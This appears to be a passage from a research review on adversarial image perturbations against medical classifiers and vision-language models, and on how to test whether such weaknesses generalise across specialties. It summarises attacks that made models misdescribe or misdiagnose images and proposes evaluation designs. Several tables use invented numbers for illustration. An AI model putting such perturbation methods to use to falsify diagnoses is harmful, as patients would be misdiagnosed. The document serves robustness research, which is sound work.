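At a limit of 8/255, the model described chest X-rays and retinas as pictures of the abdomen. Random noise with the same limit left 98% of the answers about image type and body part correct. The diagnostic answers are harder to interpret because both questions have two possible answers, and an accuracy of 40% to 50% is about what a model would score if it ignored the image. On skin images, the model misclassified as benign all six malignant lesions that it had previously recognised, at every limit, but it called at most two of ten benign lesions malignant. On fundus photographs, the more common error was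 to report disease in a healthy eye. The chest X-rays have no diagnostic row because LLaVA-Med answered "no" to the pneumonia question for every unaltered image, so there were no correct diagnoses of pneumonia for the attack to change.

This is good evidence that the weakness recurs in three specialties, though the LLaVA-Med part rests on few images. Loughzali and colleagues also directly attacked the separate classifiers for each kind of image, and the AUC fell to 0.00 at every perturbation budget, even the smallest, 0.5/255. The experiments don't show that perturbations transfer between specialties, because each image received its own. The attack on LLaVA-Med also isn't fully black-box, because the attacker had the weights of its image encoder, though they never used the language model.

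No defence gave lasting protection across the three kinds of image. Retraining the encoder or decoder seemed to help, but once the attacker accounted for the change, the AUC for decoded images fell to about zero with three of the four tokenizers. Adding random noise to the image before encoding raised MedITok's average AUC from 0.104 to 0.828 under the label-free attack at 8/255, but hardly helped LlamaGen VQ-16 or FSQ.

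### Perturbations computed on CLIP

An attacker may not know which encoder a commercial model uses. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, computed perturbations using four versions of CLIP and applied them to six vision-language models without using those models' weights. They changed by up to 16/255 only the background, outside the area that determines the diagnosis.

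GPT-4 compared each model's reports on the original and altered images and scored the change on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score means the report on the altered image gives a plausible but different diagnosis for the same kind of image.

| Images | InternVL | Qwen2.5-VL | BioMedLlama | MedVLM-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
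| Chest X-ray | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| CT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| MRI | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mammography | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Ultrasound | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The choice of model usually made more difference than the kind of image. For GPT-5, all six scores lie between 0.45 and 0.51, and skin has the highest. For BioMedLlama, a model adapted to medicine, the scores range from 0.29 to 0.93, and skin ranks fourth. The table labels the ultrasound figures for both models "predicted" without explanation, so they may not be measurements.

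These scores aren't error rates. The judge never compared the altered report with the true diagnosis, so a score of 0.51 doesn't mean that GPT-5 misdiagnosed 51% of the skin images. A model can also word its report differently when it sees the same image twice, and the published comparison includes no score for two reports on an unaltered image or for random noise. Low scores are ambiguous too, because the judge gave near-zero scores to reports that described the wrong kind of image. LLaVA-Med's answers about the abdomen were a complete failure, but they would have counted as a failed attack.

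The perturbations were probably visible. Bortsova and colleagues could see changes of 2.6 grey levels on chest X-rays, and a budget of 16/255 allows changes of about 16 levels if intensities run from 0 to 1. Three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the changes are noticeable and 5 means nobody could tell the images apart. With a budget of 4/255, Qwen2.5-VL's average score fell from 0.74 to 0.43 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.48 to 0.33.

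With those reservations, the results support the claim that the weakness recurs across skin images and five kinds of radiological image. They also give some support to the claim that perturbations transfer between models, since the attacker had access only to CLIP. They don't show transfer between specialties, because CLIP learned from general images and captions, and Ghosh and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every medical image, so nothing passed from a skin classifier to a radiology one. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that vision-language models inherit weaknesses from their image encoders. This would explain why CLIP is a useful surrogate, but the developers of GPT-5 and Gemini haven't published enough about their encoders for anyone to check.

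Ghosh and colleagues give no results for retinal images or histopathology. They expect the attack to be weaker on pathology slides because tissue fills most of the image and leaves little background to alter. That limit applies only to attacks confined to the background. It does not apply to the universal perturbation that disabled several pathology foundation models, which covered the whole patch.

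## What evidence would establish that the weakness generalises

Researchers must specify an attack before they can test whether a weakness generalises. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise starting with a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Bortsova and colleagues knew of no published robustness study in medical imaging that had explicitly stated a threat model.

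The word "robustness" covers different tests. *Lost in Vagueness*, a 2025 paper on standards for the EU's AI Act, contrasts two medical studies. One team attacked classifiers of kidney-cancer slides with six methods, each at three strengths. The other trained a chest X-ray classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. Only the kidney-slide study bears on whether adversarial weaknesses carry over.

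All four specialties could use one threat model, in which the attacker has the classifier's weights, can change each pixel value in the finished image file by at most ε, and aims for any wrong diagnosis. A classifier that withstands this attacker also withstands one who knows less, but a classifier tested only against a poorly informed attacker may still fail against a better informed one.

### Matching the classifiers

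To compare severity, researchers need classifiers that differ in specialty and in as little else as possible.

| Property | How it could distort the comparison | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Some designs resist small changes better than others | Train the same set of architectures in every specialty |
| Starting weights | ImageNet pre-training may affect specialties differently | Run the comparison with ImageNet weights and again with random weights |
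| Training images | Small datasets may leave a network more fragile | Use the same number per class everywhere |
| Resolution and colour | More pixel values give the attacker more to change | Use one image size, and repeat the test with colour images turned grey |
| Number of classes | More classes offer more wrong answers | Give every classifier a yes-or-no task |
| Accuracy before the attack | A poor classifier has fewer correct answers to lose | Report it, and count only the correct diagnoses that the attack overturns |

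Testing one architecture is not enough, because the architecture that performs better under attack can change from one dataset to the next. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50 trained on the same X-rays, and measured what share of each network's top three predicted diseases were correct. The DenseNet scored 32% and the ResNet 22% on one test dataset, but on another the ResNet scored 31% and the DenseNet 19%. Researchers who compared specialties using only one of these networks could mistake an effect of its architecture for a property of the images.

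*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* comes close to this design. It used the same architecture, image size, attack and perturbation budget on five image collections, but none of them includes skin images. Curl and colleagues included skin images and used one image size throughout, but did not train their networks on the medical tasks.

Using the same image size and number of diagnoses for every specialty makes the test less realistic. Shrinking an X-ray to the size of a skin image may erase a lung nodule, and a dermatologist rarely chooses between only two diagnoses. Researchers should therefore also attack the classifiers as clinics would use them. If skin and X-ray classifiers differ in that test but not in the matched one, the difference probably comes from how developers build them.

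### Giving every attack a fair chance

An attack that works badly in one specialty makes that specialty look robust. Most of Carlini and colleagues' advice for testing defences applies here too. Their basic checks include looking for signs of hidden gradients, such as a single-step attack that beats an iterative one. A larger perturbation budget should also never lower the success rate, and a large enough one must defeat every classifier. Changing each pixel by up to half the intensity scale can turn any image solid grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess.

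The attack also needs enough steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number and checking that the attack doesn't succeed on more images. For everyday photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while many medical experiments stopped at 10 or 20. Carlini and colleagues also recommend using at least ten random starting points and trying an attack that doesn't use gradients. If the gradient-free attack does better, the classifier probably obscures the gradients that the other attacks need.

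Adding more attacks helps only if they differ. BIM and PGD are nearly identical apart from PGD's random start, so researchers learn little more from running both than from running one. They should then combine the results image by image. If two attacks each succeed on 60 of 100 images, and 40 of those images are the same, together they succeed on 80. Robust accuracy is then 20%, compared with 40% for either attack alone.

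To treat the specialties equally, researchers should tune the attack separately for each one and put the same effort into each, because a step size chosen on skin images may work poorly on X-rays. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically. They call its items neither necessary nor sufficient, so a useless defence could pass them all.

Even a thorough attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Some methods can also prove a lower limit, by showing that no change within the budget alters an image's diagnosis. If a proof guaranteed at least 30% robust accuracy for an X-ray classifier and an attack had already reduced a skin classifier to 20%, no later attack could reverse their order. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that networks with such guarantees were still less robust than adversarially trained ones. Proofs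 would therefore settle few comparisons between ordinary medical classifiers, which fail at very small budgets.

### Measuring the whole curve

Two classifiers can look equally robust at one perturbation budget and very different at another. For each image that a classifier diagnoses correctly, researchers can search for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images for which an attack needs a larger budget to succeed.

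Suppose five skin images need budgets of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 2 grey levels, and five slide patches need exactly twice as much.

| Budget, grey levels | Robust accuracy, skin | Robust accuracy, slides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 40% | 80% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

The classifiers seem equal at the smallest and largest budgets but differ by 40 points in between. Their median budgets are 0.5 and 1, a twofold difference. Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median as the most useful single number for attacks with no fixed limit. A claim that the weakness is similarly severe should therefore specify a range of budgets at which the classifiers' accuracy has fallen but not reached zero.

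### Why equal budgets are not equally visible

A budget limits how much pixel values change, but the visibility of that change also depends on the surrounding image. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that colour, contrast, resolution and the evenness of an image all affect visibility. They recommend tuning the budget to each type of image and stating the criterion used, such as whether a person can see the change. They also point out that specialties are difficult to rank because, where a given budget makes an attack more effective, it may also make the attack easier to see.

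For CT, the budget also needs converting into density, because the value of one grey level depends on the window, the range of Hounsfield units on display. With 255 steps from black to white, one step is worth:

400 / 255 ≈ 1.6 Hounsfield units in a 400-unit window

1,500 / 255 ≈ 5.9 Hounsfield units in a 1,500-unit window

A budget of one grey level therefore permits almost four times as much change in density in the wider window.

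The window also affects how visible a change is to the radiologist, who may view a chest CT in a wide window for the lungs and then in a narrow one for the heart and muscles. A change of 5.9 Hounsfield units that shifts a pixel by one grey level in the wide window shifts it by nearly four in the narrow one. CT experiments should report perturbation budgets in Hounsfield units and let radiologists change the window as they would at work.

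### Asking blinded readers

Bortsova and colleagues suggest a test in which experts don't know which images are altered. Running it in each specialty could show the perturbation budget at which people start to notice the changes.

A study could ask dermatologists, radiologists, pathologists and ophthalmologists to judge images from their own field on their usual screens. Each reader would see an original and an altered copy side by side, at several perturbation budgets, and pick the altered one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The budget at which readers are correct 75% of the time could serve as the threshold of visibility. About 400 independent judgements at one budget would measure a share of correct answers near 50% to within five percentage points. Answers from the same reader or about the same image tend to agree, so the study would need many readers and many images.

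Suppose changes become visible at 2 grey levels in X-rays and 5 in slides. Researchers could then compare an X-ray classifier attacked at 1 level with a slide classifier attacked at 2.5, since both changes are half the visible size. They should still publish the curves in grey levels, because visibility doesn't matter to an attacker if nobody will look at the images.

Viewing the original and perturbed images side by side makes the perturbation easier to detect than it would be in a clinic, where the original is rarely available for comparison. A separate group of readers should diagnose from only one version of each image, to check whether the perturbation left the medical content intact. This test needs both healthy and diseased images, because an attack could in principle imitate disease as well as hide it.

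### One dataset per specialty

Most comparisons use one dataset for each specialty. Suppose robust accuracy is 20% on a skin dataset and 35% on an X-ray dataset. The 15-point difference might come from the specialties. It might equally come from the hospitals, cameras, labels or diseases behind those two collections. Robust accuracy on a given dataset is made up of four parts:

robust accuracy = overall average + effect of specialty + effect of dataset + chance

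With only one dataset per specialty, researchers can't separate the effect of the specialty from the effect of the dataset. More test images from the same dataset wouldn't help. With 10,000 images, they could measure robust accuracy to within about one percentage point, but only for that dataset.

Testing several datasets per specialty would separate the effect of the specialty from that of the dataset. The number needed depends on how much robust accuracy varies between datasets. Ghamizi and colleagues tested six networks on three chest X-ray datasets, which gives a rough idea of this variation. Under attack, the score for the top three diseases ranged from 6% to 54%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points across the 18 scores.

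Take 15 points as an invented but plausible figure, and assume n datasets from each of two specialties. The 95% interval for the difference between the specialties' averages extends on either side by:

t × 15 × √(2/n)

The multiplier t comes from standard statistical tables. It is larger when there are few datasets, because the spread itself is then uncertain.

| Datasets per specialty | 15 × √(2/n) | t | 95% interval |
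|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 4.30 | ±65 points |
| 4 | 10.6 | 2.45 | ±26 points |
| 8 | 7.5 | 2.14 | ±16 points |
| 18 | 5.0 | 2.03 | ±10 points |

Even with four datasets per specialty, the difference between specialties is uncertain by 26 points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to 10 points takes about 18 datasets per specialty, or 72 across all four.

The number of datasets needed could be larger. The 18 scores from Ghamizi and colleagues aren't independent, because they reuse the same networks and collections. Counting only the three networks tested on the collection they were trained on leaves scores of 21%, 9% and 54%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. At that spread, four datasets would give an interval of about ±40 points, and narrowing it to ±10 would take about 40 datasets per specialty. Three scores are too few to estimate the spread reliably, so a first study should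 measure it before the number of datasets is decided.

Researchers may not find enough independent public collections to estimate how other datasets behave. They could divide a large collection by hospital if the hospitals used their own equipment and treated different patients. Otherwise, they can limit their claim to the datasets they tested.

### No difference found, or no difference

Suppose a study with four datasets per specialty finds that skin classifiers are 5 points less robust than X-ray classifiers, with an uncertainty interval from −21 to 31. The study hasn't shown that the specialties differ or that they are similar, because the data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of 30 points.

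Similarity needs an equivalence test. Before the experiment, researchers choose the largest difference that they would still call unimportant, the margin d from the definition of similar severity. They conclude that the specialties are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −d and +d. With a margin of 15 points, the possible results include:

| Datasets per specialty | Difference found | 95% interval | Is there a difference? | Is it smaller than 15 points? |
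|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | −21 to 31 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 18 | 3 | −7 to 13 | Unknown | Yes |
| 18 | 12 | 2 to 22 | Yes | Unknown |
| 18 | 30 | 20 to 40 | Yes | No |

The usual form of the test uses a 90% interval, which is slightly narrower, so the 95% interval here is a stricter standard.

If datasets vary by 15 points, a study with four datasets per specialty can't establish equivalence within 15 points whatever it finds, because its confidence interval is 52 points wide and the range that counts as equivalent is only 30. Even with 18 datasets per specialty and no true difference, the interval would fall within that range only about two-thirds of the time. Similar severity is therefore much harder to establish than recurrence, which requires only a large effect within the new specialty.

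Researchers must decide the largest difference they will tolerate before they see the results, and they must base it on the consequences of an error. If they chose this margin after seeing a 12-point difference, they could justify setting it at 25 points so that the result falls within it.

### A four-by-four table for transfer

To test perturbation transfer, researchers could compute perturbations on a classifier from each specialty and apply them to classifiers from all four. The table below uses invented numbers. Each entry is S − N, in percentage points, where S is the attack's success rate and N is the success rate of shuffled copies of the perturbations.

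| Computed on | Applied to skin | Applied to X-rays | Applied to slides | Applied to retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 60 | 6 | 9 | 31 |
| X-rays | 5 | 42 | 3 | 8 |
| Slides | 12 | 4 | 35 | 10 |
| Retinas | 28 | 7 | 8 | 55 |

With a margin of 20 points, these results would show transfer between skin and retinal classifiers in both directions and no other transfer between specialties. Each diagonal entry measures transfer between two separately trained networks in the same specialty, so it shows whether the perturbations transfer at all. If the entry for slides to slides were only 3, the low numbers elsewhere in that row might just mean that the attack was poor.

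The table also needs each target's accuracy on unaltered images. Ghamizi and colleagues published a similar table for six chest X-ray networks but left out these figures. Their network trained on the CheXpert collection scored between 1.31% and 1.62%, whichever network had supplied the perturbations. Near-perfect transfer could explain such low scores, but so could a network that ranked the diseases badly before any attack.

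A study should use separate tables for perturbations computed for each target image and universal perturbations computed from dermatology images. Only the universal perturbations test whether a pattern learned from images of moles also fools a classifier of lung images.

Researchers must set the rules for resizing and colour conversion beforehand, because conversion can destroy a perturbation. Suppose a perturbation made for skin images changes one pixel's red, green and blue values by +3, −3 and +3. A simple average gives a grey change of +1, while a common formula that weights the colours by their apparent brightness (0.299, 0.587 and 0.114) gives about −0.5. A failure to transfer might then reflect only the choice of formula.

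These rules would avoid most such problems:

1. Train all networks on images of the same size, so that no pattern needs resizing after the attacker has computed it.
2. Compute each universal perturbation twice, once with separate colours and once with the same change in all three channels. Use the version with equal channels for greyscale targets.
3. After any conversion, rescale the pattern so that its largest change equals the budget, then round the altered image to 8 bits.
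4. Shuffle the pattern only after these steps, so that the control contains exactly the same values as the attack.
5. Add a second control that cuts the pattern into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and shuffles the blocks, which keeps most of its smoothness.

The choice of networks also affects the result. Bortsova and colleagues advise researchers to vary whatever the surrogate and target have in common. The first tests should favour the attacker by using the same architecture and ImageNet weights for every specialty. If no attack transfers between specialties under these conditions, transfer between less similar networks is unlikely. If some attacks do transfer, repeating the tests with random starting weights would show whether the shared ImageNet features were responsible.

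Twelve of the 16 entries concern transfer between specialties. If each had a 5% chance of falsely showing transfer, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Naming the three entries that start from skin as the main test would cut this to 14%, and a stricter threshold for each entry would reduce it further. Each entry also needs several pairs of independently trained networks, since one pair could be unusually alike.

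### Changing the suspected cause

A shared property becomes a shared cause only when changing it changes robust accuracy in both specialties. If ImageNet pre-training is the suspect, researchers would train otherwise identical skin and X-ray classifiers with and without it and attack all four. These invented results show how to read the outcome:

| Images | Robust accuracy with pre-training | Robust accuracy without | Change |
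|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 10% | 24% | +14 |
| X-rays | 12% | 25% | +13 |
| Slides | 11% | 12% | +1 |

Pre-training would be a partial cause of the weakness in the skin and X-ray classifiers, since most attacks still succeed without it. It would not be a cause in the slide classifier, even though all three classifiers were about equally weak at the start. The changes in attack success need uncertainty intervals based on several training runs. The classifiers should also be about equally accurate on unaltered images, since one that gives every patient the same diagnosis looks robust only because its output never changes.

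The same design can test other possible causes. To test the effect of the amount of training data, researchers could train classifiers on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 images in every specialty and see whether robust accuracy rises at each step. A steady rise is more convincing than a difference between only two training-set sizes.

Brittle features are harder to remove without also training the network to resist attacks. One solution is to rebuild the training images so that they contain only the features an adversarially trained network uses, then train a new network on them in the ordinary way. If the new network resists attacks, the change in features must be responsible, because its own training included no attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* includes a test of this kind on everyday photographs. Running it on skin images, X-rays, pathology slides and retinal images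 would test the same cause in all four specialties. Starting from random weights, as the biomedical experiments on brittle features did, would keep ImageNet features out of the comparison.

### Moving a defence to another specialty

To test whether a defence carries over, its developers should make every choice on skin images, including the training budget, the number of attack steps and the strength of any filter, then repeat the procedure unchanged on X-rays, pathology slides and retinal images. If they readjust the settings for each specialty, they show only that a version of the method can work there. That is useful, but it doesn't let a hospital predict from the skin results whether the defence will work in another specialty.

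Reusing a defended network needs more comparisons. Suppose researchers keep the features of a skin network and train only a new final layer on X-rays:

| Source of the features | Accuracy on unaltered X-rays | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defended skin network | 62% | 48% |
| Undefended skin network | 70% | 1% |
| Ordinary X-ray network | 90% | 0% |

In this invented case, most of the protection carries over, because the defended network's features add 47 points under attack. A hospital would still have little use for the result, because ordinary training gives 90% on unaltered X-rays.

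Researchers testing a detector of adversarial images in a new specialty should keep the threshold set on skin images. A detector that raises a false alarm on 5% of unaltered skin images might flag half of all unaltered X-rays at the same threshold. Researchers should report the false alarms at that threshold, along with results over all thresholds to show whether changing the threshold could make the detector usable.

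Tests in every specialty must use an attacker who knows about the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes new attacks on thirteen peer-reviewed defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers read each publication for reasons the defence might fail. In most cases, they then built a loss that gradient descent could optimise and refined it after each attempt. This work has to be repeated when moving from skin images to X-rays, because a defence may hide gradients in one and not in the other. The tests should also include an attack that wasn't used in training, because Carlini and colleagues warn that a network can adapt to the attack it trained against and still fail under another.

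### Missed disease and false alarms

Robust accuracy counts all errors equally, although some matter more than others in a clinic. Suppose two classifiers are each tested on 1,000 attacked images, 100 of them from patients with disease.

| | Disease found | Disease missed | Healthy, cleared | Healthy, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin classifier | 10 | 90 | 490 | 410 |
| Retinal classifier | 80 | 20 | 420 | 480 |

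The skin and retinal classifiers both have a robust accuracy of 50%, but their errors differ. The attack makes the skin classifier miss 90 cancers, while the attack on the retinal classifier makes it miss 20 cases of eye disease and refer 480 healthy people for needless appointments. A study should therefore report missed disease and false alarms separately at the operating threshold, the score above which the clinic acts, and should fix that threshold on unaltered images. An AUC can't replace these counts because it averages over thresholds that the clinic would never use.

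Each test should give the attacker a goal that matches the harm being studied. Someone who wants to hide cancer alters only images that show disease, so that the classifier labels them healthy, while someone who wants to bill for unnecessary operations alters only healthy images, so that it labels them diseased.

Ghamizi and colleagues point out that confusing two diseases is less harmful when both need the same treatment. They weight each error by how rarely the two diseases occur together in the labels. For example, X-rays often show infiltration with atelectasis but seldom with pneumothorax, so an attack that turns infiltration into pneumothorax gets a higher risk score. Rarity is an imperfect measure of harm because two diseases that seldom occur together may still need the same treatment, so doctors in each specialty should set the weights.

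Testing with ordinary image faults can add evidence but can't replace testing with attacks. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) evaluates models on MedMNIST under realistic corruptions, as a complement to accuracy. Such tests would probably miss a rare failure that an attacker could find on purpose. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

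How often attacks happen also decides whether a defence is worth its cost. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 3 points and raises it on attacked images by 60. If all errors matter equally and p is the share of images that someone attacks, the defence prevents more errors than it causes only when:

60p > 3(1 − p), or p > 4.8%

Someone would have to attack about one image in 21 for the defence to be worthwhile. That threshold falls if an attacked image leads to worse harm than an ordinary mistake, which depends on the disease and on whether a doctor checks the result. Two specialties with the same robust accuracy could therefore reasonably decide differently about the same defence.
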